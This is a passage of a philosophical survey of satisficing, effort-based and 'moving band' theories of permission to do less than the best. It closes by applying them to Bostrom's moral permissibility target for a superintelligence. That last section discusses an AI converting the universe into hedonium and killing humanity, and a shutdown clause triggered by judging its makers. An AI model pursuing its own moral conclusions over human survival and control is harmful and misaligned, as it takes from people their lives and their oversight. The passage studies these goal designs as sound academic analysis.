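This is a better answer to the charge of arbitrariness than picking a percentage, but it depends on a theory of blame that specifies how much concern is adequate. Chappell assumes that such a theory is available, and he thinks our judgments about a reasonable ceiling can help us decide where adequate concern begins. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but the theory of blame may then depend on the view it is supposed to support in order to supply X.

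### When doing the best is easy

If the best option takes no willpower, it is always required, because it falls below any ceiling on willpower. Suppose a great deal of good will happen if you lean back in your chair. A theory with a low threshold for outcomes seems to imply that leaning back goes beyond the call of duty, but on Chappell's view it is required. Similarly, Achilles must type the full number, because a larger number is no harder to type.

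Setting the threshold by effort can be very demanding. Someone so generous that giving away all her money takes no effort must give it all away if that is best. Chappell replies that she is only doing what she is naturally inclined to do. But in the comments on *Satisficing by Effort* he explains that "effort" means the willpower needed to carry out the immediate decision, not what the agent loses afterwards. A person who could sign away her savings in a moment of unusual calm may therefore have to do so, however poor it leaves her.

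Hobbies raise a more ordinary difficulty, which Chappell considers the most serious objection to his view. A woman drags herself out of bed to train for a marathon. She could have done more good by using the same willpower to go to the food bank, so the run seems to be wrong. Chappell answers that skipping one run may look easy, but a lifelong policy of never putting effort into one's own projects would be extremely hard. This answer helps if she experiences skipping the run as a step towards giving up everything she cares about, but it helps less if someone asks her to miss one run this month. Chappell accepts that anyone who would find it just as easy to put all her effort into helping others ought to do so.

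### Slater's murder cases

Slater's first objection was that the view is too strict with generous people, because it requires everything they do beyond their duty to be efficient. Suppose you have no duty to take your mother out for a meal, but you take her to your favourite restaurant instead of hers. If her favourite would have produced slightly more happiness for the same effort, then on this view you have done something wrong.

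*Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) argues that the view is also too lenient. Slater gives a recipe for counterexamples. For example, suppose an agent can do nothing, spend 5 units of effort to produce 10 units of good, or spend slightly more effort to produce 10,000. If the ceiling is zero, all three options are permissible, because each does the most good possible for the effort it takes.

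Slater turns this into a murder by returning to Mulgan's case of Bob on the bridge and supposing that shooting Bob is slightly easier than pushing the heavy sandbag. Chappell has a good answer to this version. Anyone unwilling to push a sandbag to save ten lives would deserve blame, so the ceiling is high enough to require pushing it, and shooting Bob is wrong.

Slater agrees, so he looks for cases in which nobody would deserve blame for doing nothing. In his main example, the building is again collapsing on two children, and saving either or both will cost you your arms. This time the second child has a cold, which you will catch if you touch him, so saving both is very slightly harder than saving one. If you are going to lose your arms anyway, it seems obviously wrong to leave the second child to die because of a cold. But saving both takes more willpower than the ceiling and more than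 saving one, so Chappell's principle permits you to leave him. A similar counterexample can be built in which the slightly easier option involves killing someone.

Chappell said that the ceiling should depend on the circumstances, so that nobody may do only a little good when slightly more effort would do a huge amount. Slater rightly argues that the principle doesn't achieve this, because the ceiling is a single number in any one situation. If it is low enough to let you keep your arms, it is too low to require you to save both children.

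Slater considers several repairs. One requires the agent to do the most good she can at *roughly* her level of effort. Suppose that giving any amount from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard, but £100 feels like a bigger step. A gift of £50 saves one child, each extra penny does a tiny amount of good, and £100 saves two children. If the agent has to check nearby levels of effort only once, she is forbidden to give £50 but permitted to give £99, which is absurd when one more pound would save another child. If she has to check again after every increase, she will keep finding that a little more effort does a little more good, and the view may become as demanding as the one it was meant to replace.

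Another repair forbids an agent to pass up a better option that takes similar effort only if that option is *significantly* better. If significance is proportional, shooting Bob becomes permissible again once the trolley carries enough passengers, because one life is then a small enough share of the total. If one life is always significant, a generous donor has to keep adding a few dollars to save the next person, while someone who does only the bare minimum does nothing wrong.

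### An agent who hates Bob

Suppose now that the sandbag and the gun are at the ends of two different paths, and that taking either path will cost the agent her legs. She may stay where she is. For most people the two paths would be about equally hard, but this agent hates Bob and has always wanted to shoot someone in a situation like this, so turning away from the gun and going to the sandbag would take her vastly more willpower. Slater uses the case against a version of the view that compares extra good with extra effort, but it also works against Chappell's principle. The sandbag is above the ceiling and, because of her hatred, takes more willpower than shooting Bob, so the principle permits her to murder him.

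Chappell could reply that the ceiling should rise for the agent who hates Bob, as it does for other malicious people, but it is not clear how far. She only has to stay where she is to avoid shooting him. Suppose that takes 30 units of willpower, and her ceiling rises to 30. Shooting Bob is still permissible, because staying put leaves everyone on the trolley to die, which is a worse outcome. To forbid the shooting, the ceiling would have to rise high enough to include the path to the sandbag. She would then be required to give up her legs to save the passengers, although someone who did not hate Bob would be allowed to stay at home.

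Chappell could instead measure effort by what a typical person would find hard. A typical person doesn't long to kill Bob and would find the sandbag no harder to reach than the gun. Slater objects that this abandons one of the main reasons for caring about effort, which was that it measures what a demand is like for the person who has to meet it. Chappell could also accept the verdict, on the ground that such people are rare and our intuitions about them unreliable, but she has a better option.

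The most promising reply returns to the idea behind the ceiling. Chappell understands a permissible act as one that a fully informed person with adequate moral concern might perform. Such a person might decline to lose her legs. But if she had decided to lose them, she would not shoot an innocent man when she could push a sandbag instead. By this standard, the murder and leaving the child with the cold are both wrong. But Chappell would have to give up the single ceiling and ask, for each option, whether choosing it shows enough concern given the alternatives.

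### Weber's ratio

Weber keeps an exact principle but drops the ceiling on burdens. He argues that no burden is so small that it never matters, or so great that it can never be required. Suppose you have a spare bouquet that your elderly neighbour would enjoy a little, but the weather is bad and your chair is comfortable. Weber thinks you may stay in the chair, although taking her the flowers would be only a slight burden. Suppose instead that you are stuck on a railway track in front of a crowded express train, and can save yourself only by blowing it up, which would kill most of the passengers. Weber thinks you must not blow it up, even though you will die.

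Weber thinks a burden ceiling gets both cases wrong. This is not entirely fair to Chappell, whose ceiling can change with the situation. It could be very low in the flowers case, since few people would blame you for not delivering them, and very high in the train case, since almost everyone would blame you for blowing up the train. Chappell has more trouble with a single situation in which small and large burdens both matter.

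Weber's alternative is to compare the extra good an option would do with the extra burden it would impose. For two options a and b, where a is better and more burdensome, the ratio is:

BUR(a, b) = (goodness of a − goodness of b) / (burden of a − burden of b)

On Weber's view, an act is permissible if and only if no equally or less burdensome alternative has a better outcome, and no better but more burdensome alternative has a high enough ratio of added good to added burden. Weber takes no position on whether burdens are effort or lost welfare.

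In Weber's trolley case, a trolley is heading towards a group of people, and you are caught in a bear trap. You can free yourself only by losing a leg. You could then hobble to a nearby bridge and push a heavy man in front of the trolley, or hobble a little further, in pain, and push a sandbag. Either would save the group. Weber gives no numbers, but suppose that an outcome worth 3,000 is good enough for Slote, the ceiling on burdens is 200, and the required ratio is 20. The goodness of an outcome already takes your injury into account.

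| Option | Goodness | Burden | Fixed level of 3,000 | Ceiling of 200 | Ratio of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the trap | 0 | 0 | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |
| Push the man | 4,000 | 300 | Permissible | Permissible | Wrong |
| Push the sandbag | 5,000 | 310 | Permissible | Permissible | Permissible |

Pushing the sandbag does 5,000 more good than staying in the trap and carries 310 more burden, a ratio of about 16. That is below 20, so you may stay. Pushing the sandbag also does 1,000 more good than pushing the man and carries 10 more burden, a ratio of 100. That is above 20, so you may not push the man.

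This combination of verdicts seems right, but changing the numbers in the other two columns cannot produce it. Pushing the man has a better outcome than staying in the trap, so any level that permits staying also permits pushing him. A ceiling below 300 permits all three options, one of 310 or more requires you to lose your leg, and one in between makes staying wrong but still permits pushing the man.

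The ratio also helps with Slater's complaint about efficient generosity. Weber imagines someone who gives all her savings to research on a disease that her mother, a medical researcher, hoped to eradicate, though another charity would do slightly more good. If changing charities would do 10 more units of good and be 1 unit harder for her, the ratio is 10 and she may keep her choice. Now suppose she rescues people from a burning building but leaves a third person behind because she dislikes him. If saving him would do 1,000 more units of good and be 1 unit harder, the ratio is 1,000 and she must save him. Chappell's principle has to treat small differences in burden the same way in both cases. If it counts them, she may leave the man behind, and if it ignores them, she is not permitted to give to her mother's cause.

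### How far must a donor go?

A constant ratio can add up to a very large demand. In another of Weber's examples, each €50 a person gives saves one life. If she must give the first €50, it seems she must also give the second, the third and so on, until she has given everything.

Ulla Wessels has suggested a "bulk discount", so that the required ratio of good to burden rises as the agent's burden grows. Weber shows how to build this into the formula but thinks it is unnecessary, because money matters more to people the less of it they have. Suppose each €50 donation saves a life, which adds about 100 units of good, and the required ratio is 20. A donor for whom the first €50 is a burden of 1 must give it, since the ratio is 100. If she later becomes so short of money that another €50 would be a burden of 8, the ratio is 12.5 and she may stop.

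How much this requires of the woman with $1,000 to spare each month therefore depends almost entirely on the ratio, and Weber does not propose one. He says that finding it would take careful thought about many cases and a fuller account of burdens. Norcross's complaint about arbitrary cut-offs applies here too. Weber connects moral wrongness with blame, so he could perhaps use Chappell's method and ask what ratio an adequately concerned person would accept.

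The ratio has a more serious problem with killing. To show that morality can require people to accept death, Weber mentions a case in which you and a stranger both need a drug that only the stranger has. Common sense forbids you to kill him for it. But one of you will survive whatever you do, so if both lives count equally, sparing him does not lead to a better outcome. The numerator is therefore zero, and the formula permits the killing. The train case has the same problem. Suppose each life is worth 1,000, your death is a burden of 1,000, and blowing up the train would kill everyone aboard. With a required ratio of 20, the formula requires you to spare the passengers only if there are at least 21.

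Weber notes that his view has the same structure as a proposal by Samuel Scheffler, who would let people give their own interests a certain multiple of the weight they give to other people's. Permissions like this don't distinguish between refusing to make a large sacrifice to save someone and killing someone to avoid an equally large sacrifice. Weber could count killing as an especially bad outcome or add a rule against it, but neither is part of the ratio itself.

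Weber's proposal also doesn't solve the problem of the agent who hates Bob. Suppose going to the sandbag would do 1,000 more units of good than shooting him, but her hatred makes it 500 units more burdensome. The ratio of extra good to extra burden is 2, so the proposal permits her to shoot him. Weber needs to exclude burdens that come from malice, as Chappell tries to do by raising the ceiling.

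### Choices without burdens

Suppose the health official chooses among her original five options by ticking a box, which takes no effort whichever option she picks. The fixed level of 50 still permits her to cure only 60 people. Chappell's principle requires her to cure 100, because she can do so without effort.

Weber's ratio is undefined here because curing 100 people instead of 90 does 10 more units of good for no extra burden, and 10 cannot be divided by 0. Weber therefore uses the ratio only when burdens differ. Under his other condition, an act is wrong if any equally burdensome alternative has a better outcome, so the official must cure all 100. She must likewise choose the best outcome whenever her options are equally burdensome, even if the burden is large.

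This condition fits well with the rest of the view when the gain is substantial. If curing the last ten people imposed a burden of 1, the ratio would be 10. With a burden of 0.1 it would be 100, and with 0.001 it would be 10,000. However high the required ratio, a small enough burden makes the extra cures compulsory, so it would be odd if they became optional when the burden disappeared.

Small gains are less straightforward. Suppose your neighbour is at your door and you could hand her the spare bouquet without any burden. Weber's principle now implies that keeping it is wrong. Yet he let you stay in your chair partly because the failure was too trivial to deserve blame, and she would enjoy the flowers no more now than she would have then. In a footnote, Weber says that readers who consider choices between equally burdensome options morally trivial can replace the condition, though he disagrees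 with them. To excuse keeping the flowers without also excusing Achilles, the replacement would have to limit how much good a person may give up for nothing. Burdens cannot supply that limit, because there are none in these cases.

Choices that affect only the agent are a problem for Chappell's and Weber's views, as they are for Rogers's. Slater imagines someone at a vending machine who takes lemonade although a cola at the same price would make her happier. If the cola is no harder to choose, both views imply that she acts wrongly. They imply the same about Slote's fairy-tale hero if he could have asked for more just as easily. For an agent that never bore any burdens, both views would require exactly what maximizing act-consequentialism does.

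## What is Hurka and Shubert's moving band?

Chappell and Weber each build the agent's burdens into the rule that determines what she must do. Thomas Hurka and Esther Shubert instead keep a full-strength duty to promote the good and set a permission for people to look after themselves against it. They published the view in a 2012 chapter, "Permissions to Do Less Than the Best: A Moving Band". The figures that follow come from Hurka's 2024 restatement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on moral demands, not from the chapter.

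The band is a range of trade-offs. It sets how much another person must stand to gain, for each unit of good the agent would give up, before the agent loses the freedom to choose either way. Hurka's entry supports this reading, since it cites the 2012 chapter in discussing a permission that competes with the duty to promote the good. People sometimes describe the band as a share of the best available outcome, as if an agent might do anything from two thirds of the best upwards, but the entry doesn't support this. It mentions a two-thirds standard as a form of comparative satisficing, which it traces to a 1990 paper of Hurka's and criticizes for ignoring costs.

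### A permission with a weight

Philosophers are used to the idea that duties vary in strength. A promise to meet a friend for lunch creates a real duty, but the duty to save a life outweighs it. The strength of a duty is its tendency to make an act required. Hurka and Shubert hold that permissions have strength too, which is their tendency to make an act permissible. A permission to secure two units of one's own good is stronger than a permission to secure one, because it outweighs some duties that the weaker one does not.

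Suppose a stranger needs a lift to a hospital, and driving him would take up a woman's free evening, which is worth 1 unit of good to her. If her permission to promote a unit of her own good weighs ten times as much as her duty to promote a unit of his, she may stay at home as long as the lift is worth no more than 10 units to him. If it is worth 11, she must drive. Samuel Scheffler's earlier prerogative had the same results because it let people count their own good up to ten times as heavily as other people's.

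The permission is agent-relative, meaning that only losses to the agent or someone close to her can justify it. If she can save either herself or two strangers, she may save herself. But a passer-by who could save either her or the two strangers must save the strangers, because her death would be no special loss to him.

### Why not a second duty?

A simpler view would give the woman a choice only when her reasons balance exactly, an objection Shelly Kagan made in 1989. On that view, she has two competing reasons of the same kind, one to promote everyone's good and one to promote her own. Each is a requiring reason, which makes an act required unless something opposes it. Suppose the reason concerning her own good is exactly ten times as strong. If the lift is worth 10 units to the stranger, the reasons balance and she may do either. If it is worth 11, she must drive him. If it is worth 9,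 she must stay at home, because the reason concerning her own good is stronger.

Derek Parfit's solution was to deny that such reasons have precise weights. On his view, there is a range over which neither reason is stronger and the two are not exactly equal, so a person may act on whichever she likes. This requires that no exact weights exist, which is a stronger claim than the plausible one that people can't weigh their reasons exactly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hurka and Shubert ask whether people would lose these permissions if the moral truth turned out to be completely precise. It is hard to see why they would.

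A merely permissive factor avoids the problem because it never requires anything. If the woman's permission outweighs a duty to provide 10 units, it also outweighs a duty to provide 9, 8 or 7. In all these cases she may stay at home, but she may also drive, because nothing requires her to stay. The range below 10 in which she may do either is therefore wide, even if the cut-off at 10 is sharp.

The two accounts also disagree about generosity. Suppose someone can have 9 units for herself or give 10 to another person. If both reasons are requiring reasons, her own interest easily outweighs the other person's, so it is wrong for her to help. But most people would say that doing the most good is always permissible, even if not required, at least when it breaks no rule against killing, lying and the like. Some philosophers defend the two-reason account by weighing the reasons in two stages, first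 to find what a person ought to do all things considered and then what she is *morally* permitted to do. Hurka objects that this counts one of the reasons twice without a good explanation. It also makes either the generous act or the selfish one contrary to reason overall, though both seem reasonable.

### The two ends of the band

The band's lower end comes from the agent-sacrificing permission, a permission to prefer another person's smaller good to one's own larger good. The woman may give a stranger 9 units instead of taking 10 for herself, although that makes the outcome slightly worse. In *Other-Sacrificing Options*, Lange credits Michael Stocker with first noting this kind of permission, in 1976.

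A view with only requiring reasons has trouble here, because both the impartial reason and the self-regarding one favour taking the 10 units. Scheffler's prerogative also has trouble if it rests on the idea that people naturally care more about their own good. In response, Hurka adds a permission for people to give their own good somewhat *less* weight than other people's.

This permission has limits, since it may be wrong to give up something enormous for a trivial benefit to someone else. Hurka's entry uses a limit of two for illustration, so a person may give up as many as two units of her own good to provide a stranger with one. She therefore has a choice whenever the stranger would gain between half a unit and 10 units for each unit she gives up. She must take the good herself if he would gain less than that, and give it to him if he would gain more.

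The figures change if the other person is her child. Suppose her duty to promote her child's good is five times as strong as her duty to promote a stranger's. The same permission then outweighs only a fifth as much, so she may prefer one unit of her own good to two for the child, compared with ten for a stranger. She may also sacrifice more for her child. Hurka suggests that she may prefer one unit for the child to as many as three or four for herself, which puts the lower end of the band at a third or a quarter.

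| Who would benefit | Agent must take her own unit if the other's gain is | Agent may choose either if it is | Agent must benefit the other if it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stranger | below 1/2 | 1/2 to 10 | above 10 |
| Her child | below 1/4 or 1/3 | 1/4 or 1/3 to 2 | above 2 |

The entry doesn't explain the phrase "moving band", but it probably refers to the way both ends of the band move down as the other person becomes closer to the agent. For example, a mother who is allowed to ignore a stranger's 5 units to keep one of her own is not allowed to ignore her child's 5.

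The upper figure for the child follows from the arithmetic (10 divided by 5), but the lower one doesn't. If a duty five times as strong let her sacrifice five times as much, she could give up 10 units for the child's one, not three or four. Perhaps the permission to sacrifice doesn't grow in proportion to the duty, or perhaps Hurka meant the figures only to show a direction. The difference matters in one of Lange's cases, where someone can benefit a close friend or relative by 1 or herself by 5. Lange takes common-sense morality to let her choose the smaller benefit. That choice would be wrong on the entry's figures, if they applied to everyone close to her, but permissible if the limit were simply multiplied by five.

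The permission covers only her own good. Lange points out that if she can provide either 1 unit for one close friend or 5 for another equally dear, most people think she must provide the 5. But he argues that adversaries are an exception. In his example, Ann's colleague Beth has recently been very mean to her for no good reason and shows no sign of changing. Ann can spend a few minutes helping Beth with a document or helping a new colleague, Chloe, who would benefit a little less. Lange thinks Ann may help Chloe. If he is right, the duty weakens as closeness decreases, and the scale of closeness continues past strangers to people with whom one is on bad terms.

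### Stakes and past sacrifices

The weight of ten need not be constant. Hurka mentions that the permission might count for more when the agent has more to lose. She might be free to withhold help to avoid a headache only if helping would benefit others less than five times as much as it would harm her. She might be free to withhold it to avoid losing her legs or her life even if others would gain nearly twenty or thirty times as much as she would lose. There may be some harms, such as being tortured to death, that nobody ever has to accept, however many lives accepting them would save.

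A changing weight also helps with the repeated demands that can pile up under a constant ratio. Much like Wessels's bulk discount, it can strengthen a donor's permission to do less than the best as her sacrifices add up. This is better than capping her total sacrifice, because once she reached the cap she could refuse to spend one more dollar to save a drowning child.

The weight can also fall. A man might have spent his working life wrongly refusing to help people who would have gained far more than ten times what he would have lost, and now be able to provide a benefit nine times as great as his own loss. Someone else might be free to refuse, but Hurka suggests that this man may not be, and that people who feel a need to "give back" when they retire may be responding to something like this. Both adjustments have limits. A person who has given away a fortune must still dirty her clothes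 to save a life, and someone who has never given anything need not die to save two strangers.

None of this settles what the starting weight should be. A permission weighing only twice as much as the duty would leave morality very demanding, and one weighing a hundred times as much would excuse nearly everyone. Norcross could complain, as he does about satisficing, that the good and bad in the outcomes don't determine the number. Hurka and Shubert have a better reply than the satisficer, because their number measures something people recognize, how far a person may favour herself. But people disagree about that too, and one weight may not fit everybody's judgments about every case.

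### When helping costs nothing

Let *c* be what the agent would lose by helping and *b* what others would gain. If her loss has a weight of ten, she may refuse as long as *b* is no more than 10 × *c*. If she would lose 1 unit, she may ignore a benefit of up to 10. If she would lose a tenth of a unit, she may ignore a benefit of up to 1. If she would lose nothing, she must provide any benefit at all, because 10 × 0 is 0.

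This is how the view avoids Bradley's couch case. The woman who closes her gate deprives 80 households of water and gains nothing, so her permission has no weight and her duty to the households determines what she must do. For the same reason, Achilles must type the full number, and the health official who only has to tick a box must cure all 100 patients. The view does not require choosing a level of value. Whether the official could also have infected 200 people is irrelevant, since that option changes neither the burden of a cure on her nor its benefit to the patients.

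The view handles choices that affect only the agent less well. Take Slater's customer, who buys lemonade when cola would make her happier. If the agent-sacrificing permission lets her give up at most two units for each unit that somebody else gains, it lets her give up nothing when nobody else gains anything. Her duty to promote the good includes her own good, so the view implies that buying the lemonade is wrong.

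A defender could restrict the duty to other people's good, which would let a person drink what she liked. But it would also let her give up everything she has to save a stranger from a mild itch, since no duty would count against it, and the band would have no lower end. Hurka acknowledges a related difficulty. Many people would say that a person who neglects her own interests acts unwisely but not immorally, and that her reason to look after herself isn't a moral reason. A view that contains only an impartial duty and some permissions can't include such a reason.

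### What a permission does not license

Jack's envelope of charity money is worth 20 to him and 100 to others. With a weight of ten on his own good, his 20 units outweigh benefits to others of up to 200, so the permission alone would let him keep the money. Worse, like Weber's ratio, the permission would let a person kill two strangers to save her own life, which even maximizing act-consequentialism forbids.

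Hurka concludes that anyone who accepts permissions of this sort must also accept constraints, which are duties not to kill, steal or lie even when doing so would have better results. Weber could add constraints to his ratio, but Hurka thinks the theory requires them. This makes the view non-consequentialist, since under consequentialism only outcomes determine whether an act is right, so a satisficing consequentialist could not adopt all of it.

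It also raises the question of whether the permission weighs against constraints as it does against the duty to help. Hurka and Shubert argue in their 2012 chapter that if it is wrong to kill one innocent person to save two others, it is equally wrong when you are one of the two. Muñoz quotes the passage in *Three Paradoxes of Supererogation* and takes them to hold that people have no permission at all to violate rights for their own benefit. The quoted sentence makes a weaker claim, that the permission has more weight against the duty to promote the good than against constraints, so it could still have some weight against both.

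In his later entry, Hurka shows what that would involve. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least 100 others, and a person's permission to save her own life is as strong as her duty to save ten lives. She may not kill just to save herself, because 10 is far short of 100. But if she is one of the people the killing would save, saving 90 others would be enough, because her permission makes up the missing 10. Many people would reject even this, because they think a benefit to the killer can never help justify killing.

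Yet some of the same people make an exception for self-defence. Many think you may use a ray gun to vaporize a blameless man who has been thrown off a cliff and is about to crush you. If he still has a right not to be killed, your special concern for your own life must have outweighed it. Hurka leaves the matter open. The answer does not affect Jack's case, as long as 20 units of benefit are too few to outweigh the duty not to steal.

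### One child, two children or neither

A permission to refuse a sacrifice is easiest to understand when there are only two options. In Joe Horton's collapsing building case, the agent has three. She can save neither child, lose both arms saving one, or lose both arms saving both. It seems obvious that she may do nothing, because losing both arms is a terrible loss. It also seems obvious that it would be wrong to save only one child, because she could save the other without further injury.

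As *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019) explains, Horton argues that these two claims together have the implausible implication that if she isn't going to save both children, she ought to save neither. Saving neither is permissible and saving one is wrong, and surely people should choose a permissible act over a wrong one. This is the All or Nothing Problem. The result is hard to accept because it would mean that she ought to let a second child die.

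The structure of the case predates Horton's paper. *The Ethics of Giving* quotes a version Parfit published in 1982, in which a person can save one of a stranger's arms, save both by making the same great sacrifice, or do nothing. Parfit (1996) noted that if the only options were saving one arm and doing nothing, saving the arm would be admirable but not required.

Muñoz reports that Horton's own solution is to deny that the agent may always do nothing. If she is willing to lose her arms, she must save both children. Her obligations then depend on her willingness, so a generous person must make a sacrifice that a selfish person may refuse.

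Muñoz keeps both original claims and rejects the principle that a wrong act is always worse than a permissible one. He calls Hurka and Shubert's prima facie permissions "prerogatives" and gives each option two scores.

| Option | Reasons | Prerogatives |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 | 10 |
| Save one | 5 | 0 |
| Save both | 10 | 0 |

One option rules out another if the reasons for it outweigh the other's reasons and prerogatives combined. The reasons to save both children have a weight of 10, which is less than the 11 in favour of doing nothing, so she may do nothing. But 10 is more than the 5 in favour of saving one, so she may not save only one. Saving one is still *better* than doing nothing, because there is more reason to do it (5 against 1). It is wrong only because she has no prerogative to save one child instead of both.

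Muñoz points out that a satisficer cannot reproduce this. As with Weber's bear trap, any level of value that permits doing nothing also permits the better outcome, saving one child. Parfit's imprecise reasons can also explain why saving one is wrong, but if the reasons to save a child and the reasons to keep one's arms cannot be ranked, his theory can't imply that saving one child is better than doing nothing.

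Hurka and Shubert's weights lead to Muñoz's verdicts as long as the permission depends on what the agent loses by taking one option instead of another. Suppose the loss of the agent's arms counts as 100 units and each child's life as 400. Saving both children would gain 800 units, less than ten times her loss, so she may do nothing. If she could save a third child too, the total would be 1,200 and she would have to act. She loses the same whether she saves one child or both, so her permission has no weight between those two options. Saving the second child adds 400 units, so she must save both rather than only one.

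The same calculation handles Slater's version, in which the second child has a cold that the agent would catch. If the cold costs her 1 unit, her permission not to catch it weighs 10, far less than 400. Chappell's ceiling on willpower could not give this result.

Frances Kamm's puzzle shows why the comparison has to be between one option and another. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café passes a building on her way there in which she could save a life, but only by letting her arms be crushed. She may do nothing instead of saving the life, and she may save the life instead of keeping her promise, but she may not do nothing instead of keeping her promise. If doing nothing came with a prerogative of fixed weight, strong enough to excuse her from losing her arms, it would easily excuse her from keeping her promise too. Muñoz explains that keeping the promise wouldn't crush her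 arms, so she has a prerogative to do nothing rather than save the life, but none to do nothing rather than keep the promise.

In *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing*, Theron Pummer argues that some permissions are conditional. A person ought to save both children or neither, but given that she isn't going to save both, she may save one. She then doesn't have to leave both children in the building, though saving only one is still not permissible overall and she isn't required to lose her arms for one child. This view is compatible with Muñoz's account of why saving only one is wrong.

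The result is still uncomfortable. The agent who loses her arms saving one child has acted wrongly, and a bystander who watched from across the street hasn't, even though she did far more good than he did and made a terrible sacrifice. Perhaps it is most important to keep the two judgments separate. She deserves admiration for her sacrifice and criticism for leaving the second child when she could have saved him without sacrificing anything more.

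### Free to refuse a better life

In these cases the permission disappears when helping requires no extra sacrifice. In *Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy*, Pummer (2025) argues that people are sometimes free not to help even when helping would leave them better off.

In his first case, you can spend decades working in medicine or as a musician. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine would pay much more, leave you better off overall and let you save many lives. In the second, you can continue with your music or take two years off to set up a company that drastically improves the delivery of medicine in developing countries. You wouldn't enjoy those two years, but you would make a lot of money and could then return to music. In the third, you can save a stranger by placing your arms under falling rubble. Your arms would be destroyed, but you would immediately receive robotic ones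 that are stronger, more dexterous and free of arthritis.

Pummer thinks you may refuse in all three cases. A permission based on lost welfare cannot explain this, because you lose no welfare overall. The agent-sacrificing permission cannot explain it either. It lets you forgo your own good for someone else's benefit, but if you choose music, the patients lose as well.

Pummer changes the cases to test several other possible explanations of why you may refuse. One is that you can't be sure the rewards will come. But suppose the company has an 80 percent chance of making you $100 million and a 20 percent chance of making you only slightly more than music would. Even a cautious person would be better off founding it, and you still seem free to refuse. Another explanation, which Chappell might suggest, is that helping is too difficult psychologically. But if you accidentally swallowed a drug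 that made helping easy, you would still seem free to refuse. You would also seem free to refuse if the burdens of helping were tiny, or if helping would not interfere with any project that gives your life meaning.

A mere preference is not enough to justify not helping. If you could save a stranger from a boulder by pressing a button, and the only thing against it was that you would rather not, you would have to press it. Pummer also rejects the suggestion that you have no real reason to help strangers. He thinks reasons to help them are everywhere, and that something has to weigh against those reasons to justify not helping.

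His own explanation is that people have permissions based on autonomy. You may choose between ways your life could go when they differ in their valuable features. A life in music has valuable features that a life in medicine lacks, even if the life in medicine would be better for you on the whole. Pressing or not pressing a button makes no such difference to your life.

The career case is convincing. Few people would tell a cellist that she acts wrongly by not becoming a doctor, and her reasons for staying with the cello don't seem to depend on whether doctors are happier. The robotic arms case is less convincing. If you refuse the exchange, the stranger will die and you will keep arms that work less well. Someone could reasonably think that you must make the exchange, or that Pummer's description leaves out a loss, since people are attached to their natural bodies.

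Hurka and Shubert's framework can accommodate autonomy without much change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that "cost" might include limits on a person's freedom to decide the main course of her life. In its example, two careers are equally good for the agent, and she may choose the one that benefits others a little less. If this permission has a weight, as the one concerning welfare does, a large enough benefit to others will outweigh it. The cellist might have to change careers if she were the only person who could stop an epidemic.

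The permission would not change the verdict in the couch case. If the woman leaves her gate open, 80 more households get water and her own life stays the same, so she has no alternative way of living to protect.

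## Could a permitted band let an AI leave large impartial value unrealized?

A very capable AI could be in the same position as the woman on the couch, who loses nothing by leaving her gate open, but with far more at stake. It might be able to do an enormous amount of good and have no savings, comfort or career to give up. This possibility matters in practice because one of the goals for an AI that the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers in *Superintelligence* (2014) depends on whether anything less than the best is permissible.

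### The moral permissibility target

Bostrom asks what goal people should give a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human. He doubts that anyone could write down the right goal directly, since our present moral beliefs probably contain mistakes we haven't noticed. He therefore considers goals that describe only indirectly what the AI should do and leave it to work out the details.

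One such goal is to carry out humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, an idea Bostrom takes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew more and had developed further under good conditions, and would act where those idealized wishes agree. But these wishes might be ungenerous, for example towards animals or digital minds. Another goal is to do what is morally right, which the AI would use its superior intelligence to find out. Bostrom's main worry about this goal is that doing what is right might be extremely harmful to us.

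Under the moral permissibility target, the AI chooses among the acts that are morally permissible for it and takes one that humanity's extrapolated volition would prefer. Bostrom adds that the AI should shut itself down in a controlled way if the instruction has no clear meaning, if there are no objective moral truths, or if its makers acted impermissibly in creating it.

How much influence people's wishes have under this target depends on which moral theory is true. If only the best act is permissible, their wishes matter only when several acts tie for best. Bostrom says their wishes may have ample room if ethics is "satisficing", by which he means that any act is permissible if it conforms to a few basic moral constraints. Satisficing consequentialism instead judges acts by their outcomes, and its implications for an AI are very different.

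The shutdown clause raises the same problem a second time. Bostrom wants the AI to judge its makers by what was objectively permissible, whatever they reasonably believed. On maximizing act-consequentialism, they acted wrongly if they could have done anything better, such as finishing a week earlier or fixing one more bug, and they almost certainly could have. An AI that took the clause literally would then switch itself off. A permitted band would avoid this by letting the makers' work be good enough. (Bostrom also tells the AI to follow the intended meaning of the instruction, which presumably rules out shutting down over a week's delay.)

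Norcross's scalar view holds that acts are only better or worse, never permissible or wrong. If that is true, the target seems to have no clear meaning, which is one of the conditions for shutting down. For the simpler goal of doing what is right, Bostrom suggests in a note that on this view the AI could do one of the morally best acts available or, if there is no best act, one astronomically better than anything a human would have chosen.

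### One galaxy out of a hundred billion

Bostrom illustrates the danger with hedonistic consequentialism, on which an act is right only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. If this theory is true and the AI knows it, the AI might convert the reachable universe into what Bostrom calls hedonium, matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains are not the most efficient way of producing pleasure, so everyone would probably die. We would also lose the much longer and richer lives that a friendly superintelligence could have given us.

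As an alternative, Bostrom imagines an AI that converts everything except the Milky Way. A hundred billion galaxies would still be full of pleasure, and people and animals could use the remaining one to build civilizations that could last for billions of years. He is inclined to prefer this but doesn't claim that it would be permissible, and on the theory in his example it would be wrong. He says only that someone who prefers it can still place great weight on morality without always putting it first.

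A satisficer might hope to show that keeping the galaxy is permissible. To test this, suppose there are 10^11 galaxies, including ours, and each one filled adds 1 unit of value. The best outcome is then worth 10^11. Suppose also that the worst option is to fill none, which is worth 0. We can ignore the value of the lives people would lead in the reserved galaxy, because it is small by comparison.

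| Test | Galaxies the AI may leave unfilled | May it keep the Milky Way for people? |
|---|---|---|
| Maximizing | None | No |
| Fixed level of 1 | All but one | Yes |
| One third of the gap between best and worst | About 33 billion | Yes |
| One part in 10^11 of that gap | One | Yes |
| Fixed distance of less than 1 | None completely | No |
| Permission based on the AI's costs, when it has none | None | No |

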